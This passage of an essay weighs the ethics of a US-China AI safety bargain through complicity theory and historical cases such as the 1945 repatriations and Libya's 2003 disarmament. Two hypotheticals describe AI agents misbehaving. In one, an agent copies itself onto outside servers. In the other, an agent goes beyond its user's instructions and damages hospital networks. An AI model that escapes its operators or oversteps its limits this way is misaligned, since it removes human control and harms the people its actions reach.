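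Britain had no alternative partner in 1941. France had fallen, the United States was neutral, and only the Red Army could engage most of the German army on land. This part of the comparison favours a bargain with China, because no other government can control what Chinese developers release or make Chinese companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. But the United States has other ways to reduce the danger, which Britain lacked. It can regulate its own developers, work with its allies on testing, and restrict chip exports to China, though export controls only slow Chinese developers and don't make them more careful. The lack of an alternative is therefore a good reason to deal with Beijing on matters that only Beijing controls, but a weaker reason to make concessions for a deal on anything else.

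The alliance also had a natural end. Its purpose was to defeat Germany, and Truman sharply cut supplies to the Soviet Union within days of the German surrender. An official who kept quiet about Katyn for the sake of victory could know when that reason would end. The risks of AI have no such end point, so a democracy that agreed to say nothing about Xinjiang while a bargain lasted might have to stay silent for decades. Its officials might even stay silent after the reason for doing so had gone, as officials did about Katyn long after the war. This counts against an open-ended bargain that includes silence or any other wrong that grows with time. A treaty could instead expire after a fixed term unless both sides renewed it, which would force each government to defend the bargain again.

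An end date can also weaken cooperation as it approaches. As victory came closer, each ally thought more about its position after the war and had less reason to please the others. Two governments that expect to need each other's cooperation on AI for decades have more to lose if one catches the other cheating. The lack of an end date may therefore be a small advantage for a bargain that requires nobody to keep quiet about anything.

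Stalin was also the likely next rival. American trucks helped his army reach Warsaw and Berlin sooner, so the aid that shortened the war also strengthened the force that then held half of Europe. The United States and China are already rivals, so this history counts heavily against any AI bargain that would hand over chips, advanced models or methods for making models more capable. It does not count in the same way against limits that bind both sides, such as a cap on training, because their purpose is to restrain a rival rather than strengthen one. Rivalry makes cheating more likely, but it is also why the United States would want China to accept a cap.

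## When a partner becomes an accomplice

Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong that comes from knowingly contributing to it. American supplies contributed something to Stalin's rule over Poland, but few people would call Roosevelt an accomplice in the arrest of the sixteen underground leaders for that reason. Almost any agreement with a repressive government contributes to some wrong, so a democracy that signs an AI bargain with Beijing has to know which contributions would make it an accomplice and how bad each would be.

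*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to work this out. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher at the Australian National University. According to a review of the book, it grew out of an encounter Lepora had after giving a medical talk in a war-torn country, when a young soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether she had become complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

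### What makes someone complicit

An accomplice does less than a joint wrongdoer. People who rob a bank together, including the one who keeps watch outside, each commit the robbery and bear full responsibility for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin illustrate contributing without joining in with an innocent example, in which the United States lends Britain ships for its war against Germany without going to war itself.

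An accomplice also does more than associate with a wrongdoer. In *On complicity and compromise*, a 2017 summary of their book of the same name, Lepora and Goodin say that pardoning a wholly past wrong, or in some cases looking away from a wrong, may contribute nothing to it. But if a thief steals again because he knows a witness will keep quiet, the witness is complicit in the second theft. A government's silence about abuses can make it complicit in the same way.

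On this account, a contributor is complicit if its contribution is neither forced nor accidental, and it knows both that it is contributing and that what it contributes to is wrong. A contributor that does not know, but could and should have found out, counts as knowing. The contributor does not have to want the wrong to happen.

That last point is disputed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz ties complicity to an intention to take part in a joint act, and the American Law Institute treated the choice between knowledge and purpose as an open question when it drafted its model criminal code. The choice matters a great deal for diplomacy. A negotiator who wants safer AI does not want anyone in prison, so a test of purpose would clear almost every democracy that has dealt with a dictator, whatever it handed over. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, good intentions do not settle whether a negotiator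 is complicit.

Lawson (2013) would go further and blame people who knowingly take part in a collective wrong even if they make no difference to it. Lepora and Goodin can cover some of these cases because they judge a contribution by what it could reasonably have been expected to do at the time. If four marksmen hit a prisoner at once, none of them makes the difference, but each might have if the other rifles had jammed. A democracy that gave the Chinese police a list of names would therefore be complicit even if the police turned out to have the list already.

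Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold for complicity. Someone who is complicit has "a case to answer", but may be able to justify what they did. Oskar Schindler, for example, did business with the Nazis and contributed to their war effort while he protected more than a thousand Jews. Their earlier article, *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011), examined aid organisations that worked in camps run by the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, who used the refugees as human shields. Feeding the refugees helped the perpetrators keep control of them, but leaving would have abandoned people who needed food. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in November 1994, while other sections stayed into 1995.

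Lepora and Goodin agree with Walzer, against Biggar, that an accomplice can be guilty of something even when his complicity is justified. They think it more honest to admit contributing to a wrong for the sake of a greater good than to claim that pure intentions make the contribution innocent. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* that doctors in fertility clinics that push unproven treatments owe more than a token response to their complicity. They could oppose the practice, reduce their own part in it, or at least declare that part and defend it openly. The same demand is reasonable for governments, although secrecy often makes it hard for them to declare and defend their part.

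### How much blame

Lepora and Goodin also offer a formula for the blame that attaches to an act of complicity before one counts any good it did. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short guide to the book, writes it as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the equation shows how they combine to determine blame. Responsibility multiplies every other term, so a bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but bears no blame. Shared purpose is a separate term that is added, so an accomplice who hates what the wrongdoer is doing can still be gravely to blame.

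Badness refers to the wrong itself, not to how wicked the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. By shooting her, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Blame is therefore not a fixed amount that the parties divide. A dictator can be fully to blame for a murder without reducing the blame of the government that delivered the victim.

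The size of a contribution depends mostly on how essential it was. Lepora and Goodin measure this by centrality, the share of the ways the wrong could happen in which the contribution would be necessary, with likelier ways counting for more. If the police have a 20% chance of finding a man by their own efforts and a 60% chance of finding him only because an informer talks, the informer's centrality is 60 out of 80, or three quarters. A contribution also counts for more when few other decisions stand between it and the harm, or when nobody can reverse it. It counts for more, too, when the contributor helped to plan the wrong, though someone who only follows a plan can still be essential to it.

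### The return of Soviet citizens

On 11 February 1945, at Yalta, the United States and Britain each agreed with the Soviet Union to return liberated citizens to their own countries. Eden signed for Britain. According to a later House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *USSR and Exchange of Prisoners*, the cabinet had already approved the policy, and the Daily Telegraph printed the British text two days after the signing. Moscow held, according to the Institute of National Remembrance's *Forgotten Yalta*, that all Soviet citizens whom the war had taken abroad must return whether they wanted to or not.

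British and American forces sent back more than two million people, most of them soldiers the Germans had captured, according to the New York Review of Books. Many were glad to go home, though the Review describes them all as forcibly repatriated. Kimmel (2021) puts the number forced to return at tens of thousands. An exact count is probably impossible. When a member of parliament asked in April 1946 how many people had protested at being sent back, the minister, Hector McNeil, replied that the army had kept no records (Hansard, 1946).

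The largest group returned by force was 45,000 to 50,000 Cossacks, including families, who had sided with Germany and surrendered to the British in Austria. British officers told the Cossack officers they were going to a conference, then delivered them to the Soviets. On 1 June 1945, at Lienz, British soldiers used rifle butts and pick handles to force the others onto trucks and trains. Some people killed themselves, and a few killed their children first. At Fort Dix in New Jersey that month, American guards fired tear gas at Soviet prisoners who had barricaded themselves in, and found three of them hanged. *The Forced Repatriation of Soviet Citizens* (Dismukes, 1996), a thesis by an American naval officer, calls the episode "a study in military obedience". The soldiers had some choice, but much less than the ministers who gave the orders.

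The returnees' fates varied more than the word "betrayal" suggests. Soviet records cover some 4.2 million people who had come back from all parts of Europe by March 1946. More than half went home, about a fifth went back into the army, 14.5% were sent to labour battalions and 6.5% were handed to the NKVD. Those who had served in German units fared much worse. The Soviets hanged the Cossack leaders and sent many of their followers to camps or into exile.

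British officials had good reason to expect this. In the summer of 1944 a legal adviser at the Foreign Office wrote that it was no concern of Britain's if some of the men were shot. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, protested to Churchill that returning them would mean death for many. Eden answered that Britain could not be sentimental, because it needed good relations with Moscow and the safe return of British prisoners whom the Red Army had freed.

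By the formula, Britain bears heavy blame. Stalin could not reach the people Britain held, so he had almost no way to punish them without Britain's contribution. That contribution was also close to the harm and impossible to reverse. British ministers did not want anyone shot, which lowers their blame, but they acted freely and had been warned. The deception and beatings in Austria were also Britain's own wrongs, whatever Stalin did afterwards.

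Margalit thinks the policy was also unnecessary. He finds "not a shred of evidence" that a refusal would have ended the alliance, or that the Soviets threatened to keep the 25,000 or so British and American prisoners they held. He concludes that Britain and the United States acted out of expediency and in effect committed a crime against humanity. His evidence does not quite prove that a refusal would have been safe. Stalin could have kept the prisoners without threatening to first, and the Foreign Office's *Russian bad faith* (1945) includes a July minute with the complaint that Moscow had by no means properly carried out its side of the agreement on British subjects.

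But this defence soon stopped applying, because most of the freed British and American prisoners were home by the summer of 1945, while forced returns continued until May 1947. The democracies also made exceptions without causing a crisis. In December 1945 McNeil told the House of Commons that people from the Baltic states, and Ukrainians who had not been Soviet citizens on 1 September 1939, were not subject to "compulsory repatriation" (Hansard, 1945). The same month, the American government told the British that the Yalta agreement made no provision for force. According to the U.S. Department of State record, the United States would compel only "traitors, deserters, renegades or quislings" to return. Britain still wanted to send everyone back, by force if necessary. The two governments had signed much the same promise but disagreed about whether it required force.

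Biggar has four doubts about Margalit's verdict that the policy was rotten. One is that the returnees were Soviet citizens, so Britain and America had only a limited and secondary responsibility for them. A state does owe more to its own citizens, but its duty not to hand someone over to be tortured or shot without a fair trial does not depend on that person's citizenship, and the UN Convention against Torture now forbids such transfers outright. This doubt also does not apply to some of the Cossacks, who had left Russia after the revolution and had never been Soviet citizens.

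Biggar also argues that the men had fought for the Nazis and deserved some punishment as traitors. Britain, after all, executed several of its own. He writes as if the returnees in general had fought for the Nazis, which is hard to reconcile with The New York Review's statement that most were simply captured soldiers. The University of Nottingham's *Repatriation*, a briefing for teachers and students, partly supports him by stating that the people the Allies sent into captivity and forced labour in 1945 were mainly men who had fought for the Germans. It adds that wives and children sometimes went with them and shared their fate, but Biggar's argument about treason cannot justify punishing the children.

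Biggar suggests that the Allies may have strongly suspected what awaited the returnees but could not have known, and were perhaps entitled to give Stalin the benefit of the doubt. Lepora and Goodin's standard is a more convincing answer to this than Margalit's. The officials did not have to be certain, because they could and should have known enough to stop. A minister who has read that some of the men will probably be shot knows what he needs to know to make his decision.

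The last doubt concerns the importance of keeping the alliance against Hitler together. This was a strong reason in February 1945, when the war in Europe had three months left, and it might excuse signing the agreement, but not what British soldiers did at Lienz more than three weeks after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan was still going on, and Washington wanted Soviet help there, but nobody has shown that the help depended on handing over Cossack families.

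By Biggar's own test, active complicity is justified only if it serves a sufficiently important good, the accomplice is reluctant and does as little as possible, and the consequences of refusing would be too severe. The later repatriations do badly on every condition. Britain interpreted its duty more broadly than the United States did and went beyond what the text required.

### Libya gives up its weapons

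In March 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Moussa Koussa, approached MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about Libya's weapons programmes. Nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors. Gaddafi wanted an end to the sanctions that had isolated his country since the 1980s, and he may have feared an invasion like the one that had just removed Saddam Hussein. In October the Western governments had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

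The agreement achieved a lot. From January 2004, American aircraft and ships took away centrifuges, uranium compounds, missile parts and a design for a nuclear warhead. Libya crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent for destruction. Its information about its suppliers also helped expose the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Libya was probably still years from a bomb, because much of the equipment was in crates. But when civil war broke out in 2011, there was no nuclear programme for anyone to capture.

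The same governments also helped Gaddafi catch his opponents. Abdel Hakim Belhaj led the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group, which had tried to overthrow Gaddafi. In March 2004, after a tip from MI6, American agents seized Belhaj and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, in Bangkok and flew them to Tripoli. Later that month, three days after Tony Blair visited Gaddafi, Sami al-Saadi, another leader of the group, was forced onto a plane in Hong Kong with his wife and four children, aged six to twelve. Belhaj spent six years in prison and al-Saadi nearly as long, and both say their jailers tortured them. Boudchar was held for about four months, until shortly before she gave birth.

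The evidence came to light because Gaddafi fell. In September 2011 Human Rights Watch found letters and faxes in Koussa's abandoned office. In one, the head of counter-terrorism at MI6, Mark Allen, congratulated Koussa on Belhaj's safe arrival and called it "the least we could do for you and for Libya". He pointed out that the intelligence had been British, though Britain had not paid for the "air cargo". In 2012 Britain paid al-Saadi and his family £2.2 million without admitting liability, and in 2016 prosecutors decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. In May 2018 the government apologised to Belhaj and Boudchar and paid her £500,000; he had asked only for an apology.

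Theresa May, the prime minister, wrote to the couple that Britain's actions had "contributed to your detention, rendition and suffering". She added that the government should have understood much sooner how some of its international partners behaved. This is close to a confession in Lepora and Goodin's terms, because she admitted both that Britain had contributed and that its ignorance was no excuse. Libya's record of torture was public in 2004, and British officials had written about it themselves.

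In one respect, the formula counts more heavily against Britain here than in 1945. What Stalin did to the returnees served no purpose for British officials, whereas in 2004 the intelligence services wanted information from the two prisoners and sent Tripoli questions to put to them. They shared part of the purpose of the interrogations, though not of the torture. The United States did more, because its agents abducted Belhaj and Boudchar, which made it a joint wrongdoer in the kidnapping as well as an accomplice in what followed.

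The best defence of the renditions is that Belhaj's and al-Saadi's group had links to al-Qaeda, that the disarmament depended on Koussa, and that helping him kept him friendly. If the deal had needed the renditions, a consequentialist could argue that ending a nuclear programme mattered more than the fate of two families. But Gaddafi had announced his decision in December, and the most sensitive nuclear equipment was already in Tennessee before anyone seized Belhaj. No document published so far shows that Gaddafi made the renditions a condition. As with the Cossacks, the democracies appear to have helped with the repression as an added favour.

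The deal ended badly for Gaddafi. In March 2011, when his forces threatened to crush an uprising in Benghazi, NATO began bombing them under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Belhaj, free since 2010, led some of the rebels who took Tripoli in August, and other rebels killed Gaddafi in October. By then Libya had destroyed only about half of its mustard agent, and the new government found chemical shells that Gaddafi had never declared. North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. That was not the plan in 2003, but any dictator asked to give up a weapon can now cite the case. The intervention may well have saved people in Benghazi and made later bargains harder to reach.

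### Dealing with a regime and working for it

In Libya the disarmament and the renditions involved the same governments, and partly the same officials, but were very different acts. The disarmament took weapons away from Gaddafi, a cruel ruler. It also ended his isolation and let him sell more oil, which presumably helped to pay his police. But what happened to any particular prisoner still depended on many other decisions, most of them his. The renditions delivered named people to men who were likely to torture them, and Gaddafi would probably not have got them without British and American help.

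A democracy is bargaining with a regime when they exchange promises that leave the regime to carry out repression by its own means. It takes part in the repression when it does something the regime needs in order to harm particular people, such as finding, identifying or returning them. One can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the bargain would still work without the act. Libya would still have lost its centrifuges if Britain had kept the inspectors and left out the renditions.

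One could object that this distinction favours identifiable victims. Money from an oil deal can pay for a whole prison, and its inmates suffer no less because no foreign official has heard of them. The objection has force, and the formula supports it, since a distant contribution to a very great wrong can deserve more blame than a close contribution to a smaller one. So dealing with a regime still involves complicity, and a government has to ask what its money or prestige will support. But there is reason to be stricter about doing part of the repression, because the harm is nearly certain, the government could prevent it by doing nothing, and the safety it wanted from the bargain rarely depends on taking part.

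### A report that names the wrong person

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a riskier bargain than it looks. Each side gives only warnings, but a warning can contain information that identifies people. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company discovers that one of its AI agents has copied itself onto outside servers, and that her managers are hiding it. She secretly sends the log files to an American safety institute. American officials want to alert Beijing at once, and the quickest way is to forward the logs.

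The company records who opens which files. If only six people opened these logs before the leak, Chinese investigators could have her name within a day. Giving state secrets to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison under Chinese law, but the sentence can be life, or death if the harm is especially grave. Chinese officials decide what counts as secret. Nobody in Washington would want her in prison, so there is no shared purpose. But the remaining factors all point to heavy blame, because the wrong is serious, the officials in Washington act freely, and they could easily work out what forwarding the logs would do.

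Her exposure would also depend largely on the officials. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has a 10% chance of finding her by itself, and that there is a further 50% chance that investigators find her only because of the logs. The centrality of the American report is then 50 out of 60, or five sixths. If the officials describe the agent's behaviour in their own words and leave out the logs, the time of the leak and the version of the software, the second figure might fall to 5%. That would reduce centrality to a third and her total risk of being caught from 60% to 15%. The warning would still add some risk, because if it mentions an incident known to only six people, their employer can infer that someone talked.

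If the officials have time, a better option is for their own engineers to look for traces of the agent on servers outside China and base the warning on what they find, so that it no longer depends on her. That might take days, during which the agent could spread. A report with less detail is also less convincing, and Beijing may want proof before it embarrasses one of its leading companies. These drawbacks are a reason to settle what a report should contain before any incident occurs. A standard form could have fields for what the system did, which networks it reached and how to stop it, but no field for who noticed.

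Ignorance is a poor excuse because a well-known case has already shown the danger. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the Communist Party's instructions on how to cover the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre. State security asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for information about the account, and it complied. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison. Yahoo at first said it had not known what the investigation was about, but the request had mentioned state secrets. Yahoo's chief executive apologised to Shi's mother in 2007, while Shi was still in prison.

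A dissident may be harder to protect than a whistleblower, because he may have caused the incident. Suppose a Uyghur exile's cousin in Xinjiang uses an American company's AI agent to copy files from a police database, and the agent goes beyond his instructions and starts damaging hospital networks. Beijing asks who is behind it. If the agent runs on the company's computers, the company can shut it down, and revealing his name would make no one safer. Washington should warn the hospitals' operators through the channel, explain how to repair the damage, and refuse to name him.

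If the agent runs on a machine in his flat, only the Chinese authorities may be able to stop it in time, and they would need his address to do so. Giving it to them would make the United States complicit in whatever the police then did to him. It could still be the right choice if patients were likely to die and there was no other way to save them. Before sharing the address, the officials should try to reach him, and the company should try to disable the agent remotely. If both fail, the officials should pass on the address without his political history. Because they would be complicit even if this was justified, they should afterwards press for his release and offer his family refuge.

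Such a choice should be very rare, but whether it stays rare depends on how the agreement defines an incident. If the channel covered the fake videos and disobedient chatbots that worry officials in Beijing, they could report a satirical video as an AI incident and ask an American company to identify the account behind it. A definition limited to physical harm, damage to computer systems and loss of control over an AI agent would let Washington refuse such a request without violating the agreement.

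## Whether to attach human-rights demands

Keeping names out of its warnings to Beijing does not help people already in Chinese prisons, so a democracy must also decide whether to ask for their release as part of an AI bargain. It could choose linkage, which means withholding an agreement, or some other benefit, until the other government treats its people better. It could run separate tracks, with diplomats pressing for prisoners' release and negotiating about AI in the same years, without either effort waiting for the other. Or it could stop mentioning abuses in order to protect the bargain. The United States tried all three policies during the Cold War.

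### A price on emigration

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging people who wanted to emigrate for the higher education they had received. According to Pregelj's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (2005), a survey for Congress, this "diploma tax" could come to tens of thousands of dollars. In practice it fell mainly on Jews. Two months later Nixon signed a trade agreement with Moscow. The Soviets would repay $722 million of their wartime Lend-Lease debt, and Nixon would ask Congress to give Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, and Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman, proposed that Congress refuse the lower tariffs unless Moscow let people leave.

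Their amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974. It covered countries without market economies, which in practice meant communist ones. A country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate, or charged them more than a nominal tax to leave, could not get normal tariffs, American government credits or a trade agreement. The president could waive the ban, usually for a year at a time, if he told Congress that a waiver would promote freer emigration and that the other government had given him assurances. The text opens with America's dedication to fundamental human rights, but its conditions concern only emigration, so Moscow could have met them without closing any labour camps.

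In the 1960s the Soviet authorities gave exit visas to about 900 Jews a year on average, according to *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, a document in Ronald Reagan's presidential library. The figures for later years come from Tolts (2019), *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*, and include relatives who left with Jewish emigrants.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Year | Emigrants (thousands) |
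|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | 1980 | 21.5 |
| 1971 | 13.1 | 1981 | 9.5 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 1982 | 2.7 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 1983 | 1.3 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 1984 | 0.9 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 1985 | 1.2 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 1986 | 0.9 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 1987 | 8.2 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 1988 | 19.0 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 1989 | 69.5 |

The fate of the tax is the best evidence for linkage. Jackson reintroduced his amendment on 15 March 1973 with the support of 75 senators. Within five days, according to Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*, Moscow let 44 educated Jews leave without paying. The Politburo discussed the tax on 20 March, and The Forward reports that Brezhnev, who had never fully supported it, worried about its effect on trade with America. Pregelj dates the end of the tax to late 1972, but the Politburo is unlikely to have debated repeal in March if nobody was collecting the tax by then. On either date, Moscow gave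 way before the amendment became law.

Carrying out the threat went much worse. In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote to Jackson that the Kremlin had given assurances that it would stop punishing applicants and that emigration would "begin to rise promptly from the 1973 level", as quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library. Jackson announced a benchmark of 60,000 people a year. The Soviet foreign minister protested privately that the letters misrepresented his government's position, and in January 1975, according to the State Department's history of the period, Moscow rejected the terms. Emigration that year was little more than a third of its 1973 level.

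Much of the fall that Jackson's critics blame on him came in 1974, while Moscow was still negotiating. Congress had also just passed a separate law limiting American government credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, and this smaller reward gave Moscow little reason to comply. William Korey, who had worked on the campaign for the amendment, said in an interview reported in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Korey* that the limit effectively neutralised the amendment.

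Kissinger claims that private diplomacy had already succeeded. In the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Kissinger*, he writes that he and Nixon brought up emigration privately from 1969, and that emigration then rose from 700 people a year to nearly 40,000 in 1972, with more than 100,000 leaving in Nixon's first term. These numbers are too high, since Tolts's figures for 1970 to 1972 add up to fewer than 46,000. But most of the rise happened before Jackson proposed his amendment, so the amendment can't explain it.

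Scholars disagree about what drove Soviet policy on Jewish emigration. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, thinks Soviet leaders were mainly bargaining with Washington, because they wanted grain, technology and arms treaties and feared an American alliance with China. Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*, thinks domestic policy mattered more, and compares Jews with the Soviet Union's ethnic Germans. Between 1976 and 1979, ethnic German emigration fell from 9,704 to 7,226 even though relations with West Germany improved. Over the same years, Jewish emigration more than tripled even though relations with the United States got worse. She argues that the authorities let Jews leave in the 1970s partly to free skilled jobs for local people in the non-Russian republics, and cut emigration sharply in the early 1980s partly because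 of a labour shortage.

Her comparison is strong evidence against the idea that emigration simply followed the state of relations between the two governments, but weaker evidence against bargaining as an explanation. A government may make more gestures when relations are bad because it still needs something, and in 1979 Moscow wanted the Senate to ratify a second strategic arms treaty.

Romania is a clearer test, because it already had normal tariffs under a waiver. In late 1982 its dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu introduced an education tax much like the Soviet one. Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would end Romania's normal tariffs at the end of June, and Ceaușescu dropped the tax before then. China is a less encouraging example. In 1993 Bill Clinton made renewing China's normal tariffs depend on progress on human rights. A year later he said China had not made enough progress but renewed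 them anyway, because American business had too much to lose.

Mosaic's *Lessons and Myths of the Struggle for Soviet Jewry* (2019) credits the amendment with making persecution "very expensive" for Moscow. Linkage is supposed to work this way, but it requires a benefit that the democracy can withhold without serious harm to itself. Democracies can usually withhold a tariff cut on those terms, though Clinton could not. Withholding an agreement that prevents a catastrophe would leave the democracy in danger too. If Washington refused to discuss runaway AI agents until Beijing freed its political prisoners, Beijing could reasonably doubt the threat, and if Washington carried it out, Americans would face much of the resulting danger.

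Many of the people linkage was meant to help did support it. In April 1973, when American Jewish leaders seemed to waver under pressure from Nixon, more than a hundred Soviet Jewish activists signed an appeal urging them to stand by the amendment. A government that keeps quiet about prisoners because it believes this is better for them should at least find out whether they agree.

### Arms and rights in the same years

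On 1 August 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act. Brezhnev wanted the Act because its signatories accepted Europe's post-war borders as inviolable. In return he promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to ease contact across borders. He promised little on emigration. Signatories agreed to treat applications from divided families in a "positive and humanitarian spirit", but Salitan notes that the Act established no general right to leave. The Act was not legally binding, and nobody could enforce it. Many Americans accused President Gerald Ford of signing away Eastern Europe, though he said publicly that the United States did not recognise the annexation of the Baltic states.

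Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented violations and sent its reports to the governments that had signed. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed similar groups, and the founders of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia also cited the Act.

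The state crushed the Soviet groups. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Anatoly Shcharansky, a co-founder of the Moscow group, got 13 years for treason. By September 1982 only three members were still free in Moscow, and they dissolved the group. The poet Vasyl Stus, a member of the Ukrainian group, died in a camp in 1985. Western governments protested at conferences that reviewed the Act. In a 1980 letter to Jackson, published as *Trade With the Soviet Union*, Jimmy Carter promised that his delegates would take every opportunity to call the Soviet record on emigration a violation. Such protests freed few people at the time. A democracy that invites citizens to monitor an authoritarian government must expect that government to imprison some of them. Orlov and his colleagues knowingly took that risk, which makes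 the policy easier to defend than one that imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

Reagan pursued arms control and human rights together, sometimes in private. In 1983 he asked Moscow to release members of two Pentecostal families who had been living in the American embassy since 1978, and promised not to boast if it did. Moscow let them emigrate, and he kept his promise. Before Mikhail Gorbachev came to Washington in December 1987 to sign a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles, Reagan pledged to put human rights high on the agenda, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*. He did not make signing the treaty conditional on Gorbachev's response. Gorbachev had already freed the dissidents Shcharansky and Orlov, and Jewish emigration rose from about 900 people in 1986 to nearly 70,000 in 1989.

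Gorbachev had his own reasons to reform, so Reagan can claim only part of the credit. But the treaty is good evidence that a government can raise the subject of prisoners alongside missiles and still get an agreement on missiles. A Cold War analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that disputes over emigration would keep stalling arms cuts by preventing trust, but Reagan and Gorbachev signed despite them. The Jackson–Vanik amendment also remained in force throughout, so Washington was linking trade to emigration while judging arms control on its own merits.

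### Silence on the way to Beijing

Nixon's opening to China is the strongest precedent for staying silent about human-rights abuses. In 1971 the United States and China had been without diplomatic relations for over twenty years. Nixon was sending secret messages to Beijing through Yahya Khan, the military ruler of Pakistan. On 25 March Yahya's army attacked the people of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, whose main party had just won a national election. Estimates of the dead range from under 300,000 to Bangladesh's official figure of three million, and some ten million people fled to India.

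Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, reported the massacres as they happened. On 6 April he forwarded a telegram in which twenty American officials condemned their government's failure to denounce the atrocities and accused it of "moral bankruptcy". The State Department soon recalled Blood. Later that month Nixon wrote on a memo that nobody should squeeze Yahya. In July Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

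The visit ended two decades of isolation between two nuclear powers and gave Moscow a reason to settle with Washington on arms. It may also have helped Soviet Jews. Freedman points out that their emigration rose from about 200 a month to 3,000 by December 1971, after Kissinger's trip had revived Soviet fears of an alliance between America and China.

It is much less clear that the silence was necessary. Nixon also had a channel through Romania, though the Chinese leaders were replying through Pakistan and switching might have delayed contact by months. This is a serious defence of his silence in the spring of 1971, but once Kissinger had been to Beijing, Washington could reach the Chinese directly. Nixon still protected Yahya until Pakistan lost a war with India that December, and during the fighting he secretly encouraged Jordan and Iran to send Yahya American-made aircraft. As with Katyn,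 the silence lasted longer than the reason for it, and by then Nixon was actively supporting Yahya.

The victims were not subjects of the government Nixon wanted to deal with. Silence for the sake of an AI bargain could likewise extend to abuses in any country that hosts the talks or passes on messages. Governments could also fall silent gradually, without signing any promise to do so. In *The Geopolitics of AI*, Passang (2026) raises this concern about Tibetans, Uyghurs and other persecuted peoples, arguing that the more governments need China as a technological partner, the less willing they will be to challenge it on human rights.

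### Sakharov on secretive partners

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then became the country's best-known dissident, argued that even people who care only about security have a reason to care about repression. In 1973 he warned foreign reporters that détente without democracy would leave the West facing an armed country that hid what it was doing. In an open letter that September he asked Congress to pass Jackson's amendment, calling emigration a "minimal right" and essential for "mutual trust", as Korey quotes him. In his 1975 Nobel lecture he made the argument more general, saying that disarmament and international trust were inconceivable without an open society.

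This is the same reason for thinking that repression raises c, the chance of undetected cheating in the break-even condition.

If this argument were decisive, the United States could not have signed any arms agreement with the Soviet Union until the Soviet Union became free. Sakharov did not go that far. In 1980, from internal exile in Gorky, he wrote that preventing nuclear war deserved absolute priority even in the most difficult circumstances. Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. At a conference there the following February, Sakharov criticised the Soviet refusal to cut missiles until Reagan limited his planned missile defences, and urged that the cuts go ahead separately. Two weeks later Gorbachev stopped making cuts in medium-range missiles conditional on those limits, which opened the way to the treaty. Sakharov was arguing against waiting for a concession on missile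 defence, not on human rights. But he plainly did not think arms cuts should wait for everything else to be settled, and he continued to campaign for prisoners.

By his argument, some human-rights demands do belong in an AI agreement. One example is a clause barring both governments from punishing an engineer who reports a dangerous system to her own country's regulator. It would protect people like the engineer whose logs could expose her, and make cheating harder to hide. If Beijing refused even that, Washington would have learned something about c. A demand to free a poet may be just as urgent morally, but Beijing's answer would be much weaker evidence of whether it meant to keep a promise on AI.

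### What counts as safe

The Human Rights Foundation (2026), a New York group that campaigns against dictatorship, urged policymakers on 2 July to approach any AI cooperation with China with "clear-eyed caution". It argued that the absence of visible opposition to AI in China should not be taken as public consent, because the state has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might object. It also said that pursuing AI guardrails cannot mean ignoring censorship and surveillance. The group asked governments to pay attention to repression but did not ask them to refuse a deal, so its position is at least as compatible with raising human rights in separate talks as with making an AI deal conditional on them.

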